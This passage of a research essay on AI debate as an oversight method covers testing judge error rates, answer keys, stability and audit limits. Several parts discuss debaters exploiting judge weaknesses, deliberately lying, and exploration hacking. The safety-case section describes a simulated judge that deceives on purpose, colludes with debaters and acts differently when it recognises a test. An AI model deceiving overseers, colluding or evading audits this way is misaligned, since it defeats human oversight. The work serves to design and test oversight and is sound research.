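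Researchers can also search for questions that the judge gets wrong. The search covers only some questions, so the largest bias it finds is a lower bound on the largest that exists. Suppose one in a million questions is of a kind the judge misreads. A random sample of 30,000 questions has a 3% chance of containing one, but a debater who knows the weakness can produce them at will. A search that finds nothing is informative only to the extent that the searcher is as capable as the debaters who will later face the judge.

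Researchers could run such a search by adapting a check that Buhl and colleagues suggest for exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. The check keeps Alice fixed and trains Bob further, to see whether her reward falls. In a subject with known answers, researchers could keep an honest Alice fixed and train Bob to beat her in a protocol where she always wins before a perfect judge. Every debate Bob won would then reveal a mistake by the judge, and his share of wins would be a lower bound on the share a stronger Bob could win.

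### The questions that debaters bring

A limit on the average leaf error rate is easier to test, because researchers can record the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge and take a random sample. But the bound for prover-estimator debate uses two error rates that are hard to sample exactly. The first, δ₁, is the error rate when the trained Alice debates the Bob from the soundness proof, which nobody can build outside small domains with known answers. The second, δ₂, is the error rate when an honest Alice debates the best possible Bob, which training may not find. In both cases, researchers would have to use the best Bob they could train.

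The protocol of Li and colleagues is easier to test. If a program makes Bob's random picks, debates with an honest Alice produce exactly the distribution that matters for her.

Debates in which Alice lies need a separate test. If 1% of the leaf claims in a sample of 30,000 are false, a judge could reject all 300 of them and still accept 1% of false claims in general. Researchers would therefore need debates in which Alice lies on purpose, preferably after training to deceive this particular judge. Even then, the result would hold only for the lies that this Alice found.

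A test result can also go out of date quickly. If a share τ of the debaters' questions changes after the test, the error rate can rise by as much as τ. Suppose the rate was at the limit of 0.01% and training then replaces one question in a thousand. If the judge gets all the new questions wrong, the rate rises to about 0.11%, eleven times the limit.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure in training concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that many of these mistakes will look unlike human ones, so experience with human work may be a poor guide to spotting them.

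A reasonable schedule would use about 300 questions at each stage of training, enough to notice if the judge's error rate rises to 1%, and save the full test for the final debaters. To be 95% confident that none of ten full tests passes a judge who is over the limit, each test would need about 53,000 error-free judgments.

Tests on the natural distribution are easier to organise but provide less evidence about debate. If no question comes up in debates more than c times as often as it ordinarily does, the leaf error rate in debates is at most c times the rate on ordinary questions. With c = 1,000, an ordinary error rate of 0.01% could become 10% in debates. A sample also cannot put an upper limit on c, because the limit must hold for every question.

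### Who writes the answer key?

The answer key must have a lower error rate than the limit being tested. If one answer in a thousand in the key is wrong, a perfect judge will disagree with it about 30 times in 30,000 questions. Experts can recheck those 30 disagreements, but they will miss any mistake that the judge and the key share. The experts should also work without seeing the AI system's answer first, so that it does not sway them as it swayed the participants in *Confirmation bias*.

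Datasets with known flaws provide a partial answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions and arguments in which experts confirmed the reasoning or marked what was wrong. After unreliable items were removed, there were 2,060 in medicine, science, mathematics and programming. The collection also includes 4,022 individually marked sentences from 372 solutions in law, surgery and Lojban.

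The marked sentences are the closest thing in the collection to leaf questions. A judge who classified all 4,022 correctly could still have an error rate of about 0.07%, which is seven times the limit in the three-level example. The rate could be even higher, because sentences from the same solution are not independent.

People fall short of a perfect score. On the surgery sentences, a majority vote of three clinicians reached an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means accepting every correct sentence and no flawed one. When programmers explained what was wrong with a flawed argument about a piece of code, their explanation matched the reference 60% of the time. The figure fell to 26% for arguments that reached the right verdict about the code but misidentified the code's errors. Some of this disagreement may arise because two experts can reasonably describe the same error differently.

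An experiment should record the judge's reasons as well as the verdict. A debate theorem requires only that the judge give the right yes or no at the leaf, but a judge who rejects a bad argument for an irrelevant reason may well accept the next bad one. Recchia and colleagues found that some AI models were good at saying whether a solution had a flaw but much worse at saying what the flaw was. They also warn that the flaws in their datasets may differ from those that deceptive or debate-trained models would produce. Researchers can use the datasets to show that a judge is too weak or to compare two judges, but a judge's passing them would not establish its error rate in real debates.

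Some subjects may have no reliable answer key. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners marked the same 15 essays from the Thai bar examination, using the same official rules and model answers. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Three leading AI models reached 0.77, because they converged on the interpretation most of the examiners held. None of the 26 AI models tested reproduced the minority interpretation on the disputed essays. If researchers had used the majority's marks as the key, they would have counted the third examiner as mistaken without settling who was right.

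### Two kinds of mistake

A single error rate combines accepting false claims with rejecting true ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a judge's ability to tell true from false from the judge's general readiness to say yes. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. (This d′ has nothing to do with the depth d.)

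A judge who is right about 84% of true claims and 84% of false ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 2. A stricter judge with the same d′ might accept only 1% of false claims, but would then reject 63% of true ones. To get both error rates down to 0.01%, a judge would need a d′ of about 7.4. Telling a judge to be stricter can therefore reduce wrong acceptances while increasing wrong rejections, but reducing both requires a better judge or easier questions.

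A few hundred questions are enough to compare d′ under two ways of presenting a debate, but not to show that a judge's error rate is within a 0.01% limit. Estimating a rate that low would require assuming that the normal curve holds far beyond the range of the data.

Researchers can also measure whether a judge is right more often when it is more confident. If so, the judge could decline questions it is unsure about. But *Stability vs. Manipulability* found that AI judges' confidence did not identify which verdicts a challenge could reverse, so a debater might still be able to steer the judge towards confident mistakes.

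The proportion of false claims can also change the judge's behaviour. UK AISI points out that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly all the work they audit is fine. An experiment in which half the claims are false will probably make judges look more alert than they would be with debaters who rarely lie.

### Measuring stability and K

Stability can partly be checked by calculation, and Bob already does this at every level in the protocol of Li and colleagues. An experiment can measure how often capable debaters find decompositions that pass his check. If they succeed on all of 300 randomly chosen questions, they probably fail on no more than 1% of such questions.

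Prover-estimator debate needs stability at the true answers on every claim the debate might visit. A three-level review with twelve subclaims at each step has 157 such claims. Theorem 6.2 allows this condition to fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of top-level questions, a stricter limit than ε. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is one review in 25,600. Confirming that failures are this rare would take about 77,000 reviews, or 12 million decompositions, with none unstable, and someone would need to know the true answers in each.

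Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not settle when real debates are stable. They suggest that most problems might either be precise, like mathematical proofs, which a computer could check, or rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. An experiment could test this suggestion on a sample of real research questions.

None of these calculations shows that the agreed rule for combining the answers is valid. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an argument that defines the same term differently in different subclaims. A judge who sees only one leaf question would not notice the difference. Researchers could plant such shifts of meaning in otherwise sound decompositions and count how many the reviewers catch, but the result would again be an average over the tricks the researchers had thought of.

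UK AISI asks for experiments with human judgment on how small changes in the inputs affect an oversight protocol. Researchers could slightly reword the leaf questions, or reorder them, and see how often the final answer changes. A single large change after a tiny alteration would refute stability for that plan, but finding many harmless alterations would not rule out a damaging one.

An experiment can give only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant K, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define K by the worst change to the oracle and the worst question. To find this limit, an experimenter can change the answer probabilities, run the plan again and divide the change in the result by the largest change in any answer's probability. The plan's length gives an upper limit, since K can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. For a plan that asks 99 questions, K is at most 99, which would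 allow the judge a bias of only 0.1 points.

Such an experiment can easily mislead, as the review with 66 favourable studies out of 99 shows. Reversing each verdict with a probability of 10% almost never overturns the majority, so the measured ratio is close to zero. Reversing only favourable verdicts, with a probability of 32%, overturns the majority about 89% of the time and gives a ratio of 2.8. An experimenter who tried only small, random changes would conclude that the plan tolerates almost any bias, when the limit is 3.6 points.

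### How much can an audit miss?

Li and colleagues prove a limit on every procedure that learns about human judgment only by asking questions. For a single level, Lemma 5.2 states that if a conclusion has fractional block sensitivity ρ, then any probability distribution over the subclaims gives some sensitive block a total probability of at most 1/ρ.

When eight of twelve studies are favourable, the sensitive blocks include four non-overlapping pairs of favourable verdicts. The probabilities of these pairs sum to at most 1, so at least one pair has a probability of at most ¼.

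The general proof picks a block at random, in proportion to its weight, from the packing of sensitive blocks with total weight ρ. The weights of the blocks containing any given answer add up to at most 1, so the chosen block contains that answer with probability at most 1/ρ. The answers in the chosen block therefore have total probability at most 1/ρ on average, so at least one block has total probability at most 1/ρ.

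The same argument applies again inside each subclaim of the light block. After d levels, it yields a set of leaf questions with a total probability of at most ρ^(−d), and reversing the answers to all of them reverses the top-level conclusion. The proof requires every leaf question to be different and every claim to have a sensitivity of at least ρ. (The debate protocol needs a sensitivity of at most ρ, so the two results match when it is exactly ρ throughout.)

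This limits what a checker can detect (Theorem 5.1). Suppose two oracles disagree only on the light set and therefore lead to opposite conclusions. A checker can't tell them apart until it asks a question from that set. If it asks m questions, its probability of accepting differs between the two oracles by at most m × ρ^(−d). This holds even if the checker sees the whole argument, talks to Alice, has an honest Bob's help and chooses each question based on earlier answers. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a checker needs at least 922 questions to be right 95% of the time under both oracles.

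Li and colleagues present the theorem as a limit on debate protocols and do not apply it to audits of the judge. To extend it to audits, let the first oracle be the truth and the second a judge who errs on exactly the light set. An auditor draws leaf questions from some distribution and compares the judge's answers with the truth. For any distribution, some set of errors with weight at most ρ^(−d) still makes the conclusion wrong. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, an auditor who checks 100 questions would have less than a 10% chance of finding any of those errors.

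| Depth d (ρ = 4, twelve subclaims per step) | Leaf questions in the argument | Highest guaranteed chance that 100 audit questions expose the errors | Audit questions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,728 | 79% | 191 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 32% | 766 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 9.3% | about 3,100 |
| 6 | 3 million | 2.4% | about 12,300 |

To do this well, the auditor has to sample questions using the weights from the debate protocol. At depth five, 32 badly placed errors are enough to overturn a conclusion that has eight true subclaims out of twelve at every step. An auditor who draws 100 questions uniformly from all 248,832 leaf questions would find one of those errors only 1.3% of the time. In a chain of a million steps that must all be right, a single error is enough, and the auditor would have to read nearly the whole chain to be confident of finding it.

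These figures describe the worst placement of errors in one argument. A small audit cannot rule out such errors, but the figures are not evidence that any real judge makes them. They also apply to an auditor who knows nothing about how the judge makes mistakes. If a judge who misunderstands a statistical method fails every question about it, one question per method would expose the weakness. Before relying on this, researchers would have to show that human errors follow topics this closely. Psychology could help by explaining which features of a question cause people to go wrong, which more sampling cannot do.

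### Evidence for a safety case

In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, an AI model would simulate the human judge during training. The case therefore needs two limits on systematic error, one for people compared with the truth and one for the simulation compared with people. Researchers can measure the second kind of error without an answer key by asking people the same questions. But if the two errors may total no more than 0.01%, and each is allowed half of that, testing each limit takes about 60,000 comparisons without a mistake.

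A simulated judge might also misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. If it can recognise a test, its answers there will not show how it answers elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that the judge model cannot deceive in this way, but are unsure whether such an argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge.

The sketch lists three objections to evidence from trial debates. Researchers may not know how low systematic error must be, results from mathematics may not carry over to subjects without checkable answers, and people may have biases that researchers don't know about. The calculations for each protocol give a provisional answer to the first objection, such as 0.01% for prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3, but the other two remain. For subjects without checkable answers, the sketch proposes checking whether judgments look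 roughly reasonable and whether they show known biases. These checks can expose a bad judge, but a judge who passes may still be wrong in ways nobody has thought to look for.

For stability, the sketch leaves the space for evidence blank.

Experiments can provide one thing the sketch needs, a limit on the average error rate. The sketch doesn't need a judge who is always right, because it covers AI research tasks in a setting where a few wrong actions cannot cause a catastrophe. It also treats each remaining error as if it had the worst possible effect, which is sensible because an average doesn't show which errors remain.

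But the safety case also relies on continued training after deployment, which keeps changing the questions that reach the judge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its development, when established safety practice uses such cases throughout a system's life. Evidence about judges would also need to be collected throughout the system's life. With 300 randomly chosen leaf questions a week, auditors would probably notice within a week if the judge's error rate rose to 1%. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would produce only about one mistake in the sample every three weeks, although the error rate would already be ten times the limit.
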